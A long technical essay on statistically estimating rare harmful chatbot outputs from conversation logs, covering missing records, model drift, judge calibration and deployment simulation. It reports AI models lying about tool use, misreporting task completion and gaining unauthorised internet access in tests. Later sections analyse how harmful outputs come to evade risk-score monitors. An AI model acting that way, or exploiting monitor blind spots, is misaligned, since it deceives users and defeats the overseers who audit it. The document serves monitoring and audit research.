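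Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. It now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also now considers it more likely that other such gaps exist. An auditor can estimate the effect of a known gap, at least roughly, but has no value of w for a platform that nobody has thought to list.

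### The ChatGPT logs in the New York copyright case

The most thorough public argument about missing chatbot records comes from the lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, which other news publishers later joined. The publishers claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles word for word. Both sides needed a sample of real conversations to measure how often it does.

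In January 2025, Ona Wang, the judge handling the evidence, raised the concern that users who get around a newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT might delete those chats to avoid trouble. The remaining chats would then understate how often this happens. In May she ordered OpenAI to preserve data that it would otherwise have deleted, and asked for a way to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the remaining ones.

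OpenAI responded in June with a draft order, filed in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) in the Southern District of New York. It proposed drawing two simple random samples of 5 million rows each from a month of American consumer traffic, one from all rows and one from the rows left after removing temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI would search users' prompts in both samples for the publishers' names and web domains and for the word "paywall", then report the number of hits for each term. If the publishers did not claim a material difference between the samples, OpenAI could stop preserving the data.

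The judge's signature line on the draft is blank. The draft would also have restricted the hit counts to the parties' outside lawyers, so the results might not have become public even if the judge had approved it.

The proposed comparison was less sensitive than it could have been, because the first sample would consist mostly of ordinary, undeleted chats. Suppose temporary and deleted chats are 5% of the total, 300 of every 5 million ordinary rows contain a search term, and such terms are twice as common in temporary and deleted chats. The two samples of 5 million rows would then have about 315 and 300 hits, a difference of 15, when chance alone would typically produce one of about 25. A sample of 5 million rows taken only from temporary and deleted chats would have about 600 hits, and the difference of 300 would be far larger than chance would produce.

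OpenAI's design directly measures how far the rate in the retained chats differs from the overall rate, which is arguably what mattered to the court. It would probably have detected a tenfold difference, with about 435 hits against 300. But searching only the prompts would miss chats in which the user pasted a headline without naming the newspaper.

The main sample came from separate negotiations. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they selected nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata and gave OpenAI their selection. If they selected at random, this is a uniform sample of whatever the metadata list covered. If they selected by date or some other feature, the inclusion probabilities would differ, and an estimate for all of ChatGPT would need weights.

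In October, the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over with identifying details removed. In a brief objecting to the order, OpenAI (2025) argued that this would expose millions of people's private conversations for no good reason. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to relate to their work. OpenAI offered to find those with search terms. Wang had pointed to a similar case in which Anthropic had to produce a full sample of 5 million records, but OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered to do so. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

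Statistically, each side had part of a good design. OpenAI was right that almost all the conversations were irrelevant, but if it had handed over only those that matched its search terms, the publishers could not have checked what the terms missed. The publishers could have read every match and a random sample of the rest, treating the search terms like the judge's flags in the running example. If a random sample of 300,000 unmatched conversations had contained nothing relevant, at most about 200 relevant ones would have been left among the 20 million, and over 19 million conversations would have stayed private.

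The sampling frame changed again in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter that blocks reproduction of protected books and articles, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these conversations as recently discovered. If the metadata list did not include them, none could have entered the sample of 20 million. They also date from a time when copying was presumably more common.

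The publishers filed a motion for sanctions on July 9. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts what the company had told the court. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its earlier brief, OpenAI said that it compresses old logs and cannot search their text without first unpacking billions of conversations. It has also said that deletion keeps its promise to users who remove their chats.

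The alleged deletion would bias the estimated rate only if the lost logs differed from the others. Losing half the logs at random would not bias it, but a small loss concentrated among people reading articles for free could bias it substantially.

In October 2026 OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' summary of the company's brief, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI added that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. The publishers' motion was about training and was still pending in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

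Twenty-four in 20 million chats is 1.2 per million. If the sample was random, a 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. Missing chats are a bigger source of uncertainty than sampling error, because the sample contains only consumer chats, and presumably none that users had deleted before the preservation order. If deleted chats were 5% of the total and 21 times as likely as the others to contain a copied article, the rate would double to 2.4 per million, which is still tiny. So OpenAI's claim that verbatim copying is rare in ordinary use seems fairly safe, provided that the expert's search caught most of the copying and that the claim excludes the period before the filter.

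Even at a rate as low as 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim copies. The 88 million older logs would contain about 106 at the same rate, or about 1,060 if copying had been ten times as common before the filter. The rate also excludes close paraphrases and summaries that save a reader from visiting the newspaper's site.

### Complaints and flags

Even when the log is complete, reviewers may work from a list of conversations that users complained about or software flagged, which leaves out most of the log. Complaints are a particularly misleading frame for harmful outputs because the user is often pleased with the output. Someone who gets help with a fraud has no reason to report the chatbot, though someone who is refused might.

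In the running example, suppose 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations gave users the forbidden help they wanted, and the other 200 upset users. If a tenth of the upset users complain and none of the others do, reviewers will see 20 harmful conversations. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 200, and reviewers could not detect the other 800 from the complaints.

The September 2026 experiment by Kawano and colleagues used a milder form of selection, because every reply had some chance of entering the sample. The experiment over-selected rejected replies, and larger samples did not remove the resulting bias. Users had given the replies they chose an average score of 81.7 out of 100, and the ones they rejected 54.1. Chosen replies were sampled at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, which implies that the estimated average score was about 3.7 points too low.

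On the experiment's figures, the difference estimator would remove only about a fifth of this bias. The judge, a small language model, scored chosen replies only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while users scored them about 28 points higher, so the judge underrated chosen replies relative to rejected ones by about 23 points. Kawano and colleagues add that nobody can test a model of the selection process using the selected labels alone.

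For rare harms, a very slight tendency in the selection is enough to ruin an estimate. In a 2018 paper on large but unrepresentative samples, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng expressed the error of a plain sample average as

correlation × √[(N − n)/n] × (standard deviation of y),

where the correlation is between a record's value and whether it entered the sample. In the running example, with 10,000 labels, the square root is about 31.6 and the standard deviation of y is 0.01. A correlation of just 0.001 makes the error about 3.2 in 10,000, more than three times the true rate. This is what happens if harmful conversations are about four times as likely as harmless ones to reach a reviewer. The correlation in the Kawano experiment was about 0.03 in the smallest sample.

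Complaints are still worth reading. An auditor can treat them like the judge's flags by reading every one and randomly sampling the rest of the log to cover users who did not complain.

### How election audits treat missing ballots

Election auditors also draw samples from a list that may be incomplete. In a risk-limiting audit, the frame is the ballot manifest, which lists the containers of ballots and the number in each. Sometimes the manifest is wrong, or an auditor can't find a selected ballot.

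In 2012, Jorge Bañuelos and Philip Stark proposed a rule for handling missing ballots in election audits, called "phantoms to evil zombies". Officials first need an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, for instance from the record of who voted. If the ballot manifest lists fewer, the auditors add imaginary ballots, called phantoms, until the numbers match. They then draw the sample from the enlarged list. Whenever they draw a phantom or a ballot they can't find, they count it in the way worst for the announced winner.

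This keeps the audit's guarantee, because the error can only make the evidence for the winner look weaker than it is. Bañuelos and Stark point out that auditors need to assume the worst only about missing ballots that come up in the sample, not about all of them in advance, because random sampling accounts for the proportion that are missing.

The rule adds little work in most elections. Suppose 50 of 100,000 ballots are missing and the winning margin is 10,000 votes. If the original count credited all 50 to the winner and every one was really for the loser, the margin would fall by only 100 votes. A sample of 1,000 ballots would include a missing one at most about half the time, and the auditors could make up for it by examining a few more ballots.

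If a chatbot had 10 million conversations and the same share were missing, its log would lack 5,000 of them. A uniform sample of 10,000 would include five phantoms on average, and the rule would count each as 1,000 harmful conversations. If the log contained 1,000 harmful conversations, the estimated total would average 6,000. Assuming the worst about missing records takes up only 1% of the margin in the election example, but here it adds five times the number of harmful conversations in the log.

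Under this rule, an auditor with those 5,000 conversations missing could still show that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's conversations were harmful, but not that fewer than 2 in 10,000 were. The auditor would also need a count of conversations from a source other than the log, in place of the record of who voted. Billing records or the servers' request counts might provide this count. A large gap between it and the log would be a reason to look for the missing conversations before estimating anything.

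## Models, users and filters that change over time

An audit covers a period that has already ended, but people tend to read its result as describing the chatbot today. Since then, the company may have released a new model or changed a filter, as OpenAI did in the copyright dispute, and users may have found a new jailbreak. Changes within the logged period do not bias an estimate for that period. The estimate can be biased when somebody applies it to another period or corrects a judge with error rates from an earlier one.

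### A log that changes while the auditor samples it

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased whether harm is rising, falling or confined to one afternoon, because each record contributes its own label to the estimated total on average. The estimated daily totals therefore add up to an unbiased estimate for the month, even if the days differ.

The auditor has to record the inclusion probability that applied at each draw. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a day for 30 days. On each of 29 days, the log has a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. On the other day, a jailbreak spreads and the log has two million, 2,000 of them harmful. The true rate for the month is 4,900 in 31 million, or about 1.58 per 10,000.

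Each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection on an ordinary day and a 1 in 2,000 chance on the busy day. Weighting by the inverse of these probabilities gives 4,900 on average. Averaging the 30,000 labels without weights would give 1.3 per 10,000, about 18% too low, because the busy day makes up 1/30 of the sample but 2/31 of the log.

### Learning from earlier labels

An auditor may also want to change the sampling probabilities in response to reviewers' findings, for example to sample more conversations that resemble a newly discovered jailbreak. The estimate stays unbiased if each probability depends only on what the auditor knew before that draw.

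Suppose the records arrive in order. Let fₜ be the current prediction for record t, πₜ its inclusion probability, and ξₜ a variable that is 1 if the record enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The record contributes

Δₜ = fₜ + (yₜ − fₜ) × ξₜ/πₜ

to the difference estimator. Given everything that happened before record t, both fₜ and πₜ are fixed numbers. Only ξₜ is random, and its average is πₜ, so the average of Δₜ is fₜ + (yₜ − fₜ) = yₜ.

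The error Δₜ − yₜ therefore averages zero at every step, whatever the earlier labels were. The running sum of these errors is a martingale, like the winnings from the fair bets behind a confidence sequence, so it averages zero however the auditor chooses the next step. The estimated total over the whole log has expected value T. Errors at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance is the average value of Σ (yₜ − fₜ)² × (1/πₜ − 1), the same formula as for a design fixed in advance.

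Zrnic and Candès use this argument in the sequential version of active inference. Their procedure retrains the model after each batch of labels and samples the next record with a probability based on the model's current uncertainty. It lowers that probability if reviewers have used more labels so far than an even spread of the budget would allow. By default, half of each probability comes from uniform sampling, which keeps every probability above zero.

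Zrnic and Candès assume that records are independent draws from a stable source, so every Δₜ has the same average. In a fixed log, each Δₜ has that record's own label as its average, so the total is unbiased even if the source changes. Their confidence interval also requires that the model and the sampling rule stabilize as labels accumulate, and that no single record contributes too much of the variance. New jailbreaks could keep the model and the sampling rule from stabilizing, and a missed harm with a weight of 1,000 violates the variance condition.

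Going back to sample more of the earlier records takes more care. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random conversations from the running example, stops if none is harmful, and otherwise reads another 10,000 and pools the two samples. The second sample lowers many of the estimates that were too high, but estimates of zero stay at zero because the auditor stops. The average estimate is therefore about 816 harmful conversations instead of 1,000. An auditor who wants to use the results to decide when to stop needs a confidence sequence.

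Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, allow the auditor to choose any unlabeled record next, as long as the total number of labels is fixed. Before each draw, the auditor gives every remaining record a probability q. The label then yields a separate estimate of the whole total:

(labels found so far) + (predictions for all other records) + (y − f)/q for the record just drawn.

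Given the past, the expected value of the last term is the total error of the remaining predictions, so each of these estimates is unbiased, and so is their unweighted average. The interval requires every remaining record's chance of selection to be at least a fixed fraction of its chance under uniform sampling. On eight datasets, this method nearly always needed fewer labels than the sequential one, which cannot return to a record it has skipped, but uniform sampling sometimes did better than either. This method also needs a complete log, so it suits an audit after the period has closed.

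### A risk score that gets worse

A risk score trained on last year's harms may be worse at finding this year's. Dobi and colleagues simulated this for Pinterest's design. They kept the labels and view counts of 300,000 artificial items fixed and replaced the scores with ones that were worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 items under each condition.

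| Score | Bias | Width of the range of estimates | Violating share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderately worse | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
| Much worse | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

The bias is no larger than chance would produce in 500 trials. To regain the lost precision, an auditor would need about 1.6 times as many labels with the moderately worse score and 2.7 times as many with the much worse one. Sampling by views alone gave a range about 1.85 times as wide as the original score did, so even the much worse score was better than none. The effective sample size hardly changed, so an auditor watching only that figure would have missed the problem. For this reason, Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

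Only the score changes in the "score drift" simulation, so it does not cover a rising harm rate or a labeler that becomes less accurate. It draws the scores of all violating items from the same distribution, so it also omits cases where one kind of violation tends to get low scores, as might happen if users tried to evade the score. The widths come from the spread of 500 estimates, but an auditor has only one sample. The simulation does not show how often an interval calculated from one sample would contain the true value.

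*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested coverage, or how often confidence intervals contain the true value, on artificial pools of 4,000 records. In its hardest case, the true value moved from 0.0065 to −0.104 while everything the auditor could see stayed the same. With about 100 labels, nominal 95% intervals had 88.9% coverage when sampling was based on past prediction errors, compared with 93.9% under uniform sampling. Sampling based on past errors also made the estimate's typical error about 15% larger. The estimator was unbiased under both designs, but past errors had become a poor guide to where labels were most useful.

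When Pinterest replaces a score model, it runs both versions and checks that the two estimates agree within sampling error. Dobi and colleagues report that the differences so far have been modest changes in interval width, as the theory predicts.

### One bad day in a month

An unbiased monthly average can hide a sharp one-day rise in the harm rate. If the rate is ten times its usual level on one day out of 30, the average is (29 × 1 + 10)/30 = 1.3 times the usual rate. A company that had promised to stay below twice the usual rate would meet that limit on average, even though the rate on that day was five times the limit.

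The sample may include no harmful conversations from the bad day. Suppose an ordinary day has 1,000 harmful conversations in 10 million, as in the running example, and the bad day has 10,000. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations over the month, about 333 come from the bad day, and there is a 72% chance that none of those is harmful. If they read 10,000 every day instead, they would find about ten harmful conversations on the bad day and one on an ordinary day.

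The same day would be easier to see in a shorter average. It would raise a seven-day average to about 2.3 times the usual rate. But Pinterest's seven-day averages are less precise than they seem if daily estimates are positively correlated. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the standard error of the weekly average is about 56% higher than the formula for independent days gives.

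If the auditor draws a separate random sample each day, the sampling errors are independent even when the true daily rates are correlated, so an estimate of what happened that week needs no adjustment for the correlation. The auditor does need to adjust for it when judging whether the underlying tendency has changed.

### Reusing last month's calibration

A judge's flags are available for every conversation, so an auditor could label a sample once and use the results to interpret the flags for months. Whether this works depends on which results the auditor reuses.

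The share of flagged conversations that are harmful depends on how common harm is, so an old estimate of that share can go out of date even if the judge works exactly as before. In the running example, 90% of flagged conversations are harmful, as are about 1 in 100,000 unflagged ones. Suppose the number of harmful conversations then rises tenfold to 10,000, and the judge still catches 90% of them and raises 100 false alarms. It now flags 9,100 conversations, and applying the old shares gives an estimate of about 8,290 harmful ones, which is 17% too low. If the number of harmful conversations instead falls to 100, the old shares give about 271, nearly three times the true number.

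The Rogan–Gladen correction uses recall and the false-positive rate instead, and gives the right answer in both cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction remains valid when the share of truly harmful records changes, as long as the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. A new jailbreak can easily change those rates. If the judge caught only 45% of the 10,000 harmful conversations, the correction would give an estimate of 5,000.

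*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes reusing an old calibration only if it passes a test of whether it still holds. This is sensible, but a small test for a rare harm will often pass when it should fail. If the judge's recall fell to 45% while the number of harmful conversations stayed at 1,000, it would miss 550 of them, and a random sample of 9,000 unflagged conversations would still have about a 61% chance of containing none of those 550.

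The reference labels can also change if a language model supplies them. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, recall on an expert-labeled test set differed by 18 percentage points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and false-positive rates differed by six points. Switching between those two models could change the measured rate substantially even if what users saw stayed the same. Pinterest uses a fixed model version where it can and retests the labeler at every update.

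According to Dobi and colleagues, daily changes in the estimated rate in many policy areas come more from labeling decisions and changes in what people post than from sampling error. Labeling more items would not remove the changes from those two sources.

### Scores that stand in for labels

Product experiments are a good test of reused calibrations, because the company changes the system on purpose and can measure the result both ways. Xu and colleagues describe how Pinterest does this for about 100 experiments a day, using its sitewide estimates of the share of views in each score range that belongs to a category. For one arm of an experiment (a group of users who see the same version), the estimate is

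sum over score ranges of (share of the arm's views in the range) × (sitewide share of that range in the category).

The experiment arm needs no labels of its own. Pinterest updates the sitewide shares using new labels, so gradual change across the site does not make the shares obsolete. The method still assumes that a given score means the same thing in the experiment as elsewhere.

In about 300 audits, Pinterest compared these surrogate estimates with estimates from labels. The surrogate's 95% interval contained the label-based estimate 92% of the time, and the two intervals overlapped 96% of the time. Xu and colleagues consider the overlap rate easier to interpret. If both intervals were accurate, independent and about equally wide, they would not overlap in fewer than 1% of audits. They did not overlap in 4%, so the surrogate is probably biased in some cases.

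One experiment removed content with high scores in two categories:

| | Reduction from labels | Reduction from scores |
|---|---|---|
| First category | 19.4% | 27.0% |
| Second category | 23.5% | 36.0% |

The surrogate overstated the effect of both filters. Sampling error could explain either gap, but so could the content that replaces what a filter removes. When a filter removes everything above a certain score, users who like a category may get replacements that belong to it more often than the replacements' scores suggest. Xu and colleagues write that every surrogate estimate lay within the interval from labels, but one of their estimates, 0.87%, is just below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%.

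The surrogate's main advantage is that it can detect small changes. In another experiment, the labels and the surrogate both gave a fall of about 0.16 percentage points in one category, from about 3.8%. The fall measured with the labels was not distinguishable from chance (p ≈ 0.31). The surrogate showed a fall on nearly every day, and a test that counted those days gave p < 0.001.

That test is convincing evidence that the mix of scores changed, but weaker evidence that the content did, because every day's estimate uses the same calibration. If scores meant something slightly different in the experiment, each day's estimate would be off in the same direction, and adding more days would make the biased result look more certain. Xu and colleagues find that a single calibration works well across countries, but warn that the same score for AI-generated images may mean different things in art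 and in home decor.

These categories cover roughly 1% to 4% of views. For a harm that occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, the calibration would depend on very few harmful examples in the low score ranges.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most thorough test of using rates from one period to predict those in the next. They took users' conversations with one model, removed the last reply, and had the next model write a new one. They used a grader to measure how often the new replies contained misbehavior. This rate was their forecast for the new model. After the release, they used the same grader to measure the rate in real traffic.

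The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before looking at the results, though it improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

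Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven right. Three of its six failures were ties in which it found no extremist content from any model, and counting those ties as failures is slightly harsh. Some of the 13 changes may also be partly noise. For example, the measured fall in extremist content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 corresponds to a drop from about four cases to two.

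Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
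| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, much worse than assuming no change.

Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better than that assumption. It was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three behaviours largely determine this result. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancels its loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking makes its average worse.

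The simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. Large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change that much. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

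### Changed conversations or imperfect replay

A forecast can fail because users start having different conversations, or because the simulation does not reproduce how the model runs in the product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Any gap between the replay on its own conversations and GPT-5.4's real traffic must come from the simulation. The gap between the two replays shows the effect of the changed conversations.

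Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the replay was imperfect mainly because it ran the model through different software from the real product, a problem it has since fixed. This is encouraging for the method, but a factor of 2.5 is still a large error for an auditor who wants to apply an earlier rate to a later deployment. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also released only a few months apart, and a product with new abilities could change what users ask much more than that update did.

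Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more between weeks of a single deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, so users were not the only cause. An auditor should therefore not assume a rate will stay the same until the next release. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

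Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they worked with may have changed. For coding agents, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. When a model judged which of two records was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, up from 11.6% without that access.

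OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI cautions against reading this as a measure of safety for outside users, whose tasks differ from those of its staff.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

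Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private logs, so the company also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. In predicting which of two models would misbehave less, the WildChat forecasts were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

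Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If a forecast based on WildChat was 1 in 10,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 900. Such forecasts can distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but they are far too imprecise to replace a sample from the actual log.

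Errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A few enormous misses probably account for much of this figure, since the average error for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. But short conversations give a model little opportunity to misreport a long task, which is a clear reason for WildChat to do badly here. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

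Outside auditors also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the effect was largest when the model concealed its uncertainty.

### Planning a sample for change

An auditor who expects change can stratify the sample by day and model version, which gives an unbiased estimate for each group as well as for the whole log. Group boundaries are most useful where the company changed something, such as a filter or system prompt, because the auditor can then compare the periods before and after the change.

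A new release may have little traffic at first, so it needs labels reserved for it. Suppose a new version produced 2% of the running example's conversations, or 200,000. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and spread the other 9,000 labels evenly over the unflagged ones, only 180 of those labels go to the new version. The table compares this with reserving 2,000 labels for the new version's unflagged conversations.

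| Division of the 9,000 labels | Bound for new version | Bound for old version | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 3,300 | 3,330 | 333 |
| 2,000 reserved for new version | 300 | 4,190 | 371 |

The bounds are 95% upper confidence limits on missed harms when reviewers find none. The standard errors assume that the 100 missed harms are spread in proportion to traffic. The reserve makes the overall estimate about 11% less precise, but it lowers the bound for the model that most users will soon have by a factor of 11.

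Releases do not always come on schedule, so the auditor can hold the reserve until one happens. If there is no release, reviewers can use the reserve to label a second random sample of the whole period. The auditor should set each sample's weight in advance so that the first results cannot influence the choice.

Dividing by day has more modest benefits. If the running example's log covered 30 days, each day would get about 300 of the 9,000 labels. Even if none of those 300 conversations were harmful, there could still be up to about 3,300 missed harms that day, so a daily sample cannot rule out a bad day. It does guarantee that some conversations from every day are read. The judge's daily flag counts have no sampling error and would show a sudden rise in any harm the judge detects, so the auditor can use them to decide which days to check first.

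If paying customers get a new model first, a difference in harm rates between versions may reflect the customers as much as the model. The company can avoid this by assigning the new version to randomly chosen users for the first week. The auditor can then use the reserved labels to correct the judge separately for the new version.

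## Harmful outputs that the risk score misses or is made to miss

Pinterest simulated scores with increasing random error, and even the worst of them was better than no score. But a real score can be worse than none if harmful outputs are concentrated among the conversations it rates as safe, because most of the auditor's labels then go to conversations rated as risky, which contain few of the harmful outputs.

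### How harm moves to low scores

Users deliberately cause some of the risk score's misses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, warns that sophisticated attackers continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them. Attackers rarely see the score, but they do see refusals and closed accounts, and can keep using methods that lead to neither.

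Filtering has a similar effect even if nobody tries to evade it. If the company in the running example blocked every flagged reply, the 900 flagged harms would disappear, and the flags would be useless for finding the 100 missed ones that remained.

A company may also train its chatbot to give replies that score low. This can make the chatbot less harmful, or it can lead to harmful replies that still score low, and the number of flags falls either way. If the training moved 1,000 harmful conversations into the unflagged group, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one. An auditor would do better with a score that the company doesn't use for filtering or training.

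Some harm comes from what a model does on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. The company had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find the four cases, one of which went undetected from January until August. If each case was a single transcript, a uniform sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. A scan can find events this rare, but only if its search criteria match them. Recent models may also be harder to monitor than they seem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

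### An unbiased estimate that is usually zero

Suppose all 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example are now unflagged, and the 1,000 flagged ones are all harmless. The estimates remain unbiased because every conversation still has a known, positive chance of selection. The table compares the earlier designs, all using Horvitz–Thompson or Hansen–Hurwitz weights.

| Design, 10,000 labels or draws | Standard error, judge works as before | Standard error, all harms unflagged | Chance of finding none of the unflagged harms |
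|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| Proportional to old score, with replacement | 1,000 | 3,160 | 90% |
| Square root of old score, with replacement | 326 | 1,015 | 38% |
| All flagged, the rest uniform | 333 | 1,054 | 41% |

The last column is for the log in which all 1,000 harms are unflagged. Sampling in proportion to the old score sends about 9,000 of the 10,000 draws to flagged conversations. On each draw, an unflagged conversation has only about a 1 in 100 million chance of selection, so the variance is

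(1/10,000) × (1,000 × 100,000,000 − 1,000²) ≈ 10,000,000,

and the standard error is about 3,160. About 90% of samples give an estimate of zero with an estimated standard error of zero. Another 9% contain one harmful conversation and give an estimate of 10,000. The average over all samples is still 1,000.

With a uniform sample, using the judge's flags as predictions now makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them. The judge makes 2,000 mistakes (1,000 false alarms and 1,000 missed harms), which raises the difference estimator's standard error from 447 to about 1,414. Without the flags, the standard error would be 1,000.

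Complete evasion is easy to notice, because reviewers who used to find 900 harmful conversations among the flagged ones would find none. New harm that appears alongside the old is much harder to notice. Suppose the 900 flagged harmful conversations remain and the number of missed ones grows from 100 to 1,000. An auditor who reads every flagged conversation and 9,000 others has a 41% chance of finding exactly 900 harmful conversations, compared with 91% before the increase. Finding exactly 900 is therefore weak evidence that missed harm has not increased, because that result is only about 2.2 times as likely without the increase as with it.

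### The best design against an informed opponent

Imagine an opponent who knows every qᵢ and can place T harmful conversations anywhere in the log. The Hansen–Hurwitz variance is

(1/n) × (Σ yᵢ/qᵢ − T²),

so the opponent makes it as large as possible by choosing the T conversations with the smallest qᵢ.

To find the auditor's best response, first average Σ yᵢ/qᵢ over every possible placement of the T harms. Each conversation is harmful in a share T/N of the placements, so the average is

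(T/N) × Σ 1/qᵢ.

Because the qᵢ add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ 1/qᵢ ≥ N², with equality only when all the qᵢ are the same. The average sum over placements is therefore at least NT. The worst placement's sum is at least as large as the average, so no design can guarantee a sum below NT. Uniform sampling gives exactly NT for every placement, so it has the smallest possible worst-case variance.

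*Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) proves a more general result that covers every unbiased estimator and every design with an expected sample size of at most n. The result assumes that the auditor knows a lower and an upper limit for each record's value. The best strategy is to sample records independently, with probabilities proportional to the distance between the limits and capped at 1, and then apply a difference estimator that predicts each record's value as the midpoint of its limits.

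With yes/no labels, each record can add between 0 and 1 to the total, so every record gets the same inclusion probability. If the target is the number of views that went to violating posts, a post with 1,000 views can add between 0 and 1,000, while a post with one view can add at most 1. Sampling in proportion to views, without using a risk score, is then the best protection against an informed opponent.

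An auditor measuring rare harms should not copy the whole strategy. It predicts 1/2 for every conversation, which protects against a log where half the conversations are harmful. In the running example, it would give a standard error of about 50,000 because independent sampling makes the sample size vary. If the auditor instead draws exactly 10,000 conversations, the predictions of 1/2 cancel and the estimator becomes the ordinary uniform one, with a standard error of 1,000. The uniform estimator's worst-case variance over all possible logs exceeds the theoretical minimum by only one part in ten million.

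An earlier result in *A Minimax Approach to Randomization and Estimation in Survey Sampling* (Stenger, 1979) leads directly to simple random sampling and the sample average. It covers only linear estimators that, when every sampled record has the same value, give that value as the estimated average. Predicting 1/2 breaks this condition when the sample size varies.

### Mixing uniform and targeted draws

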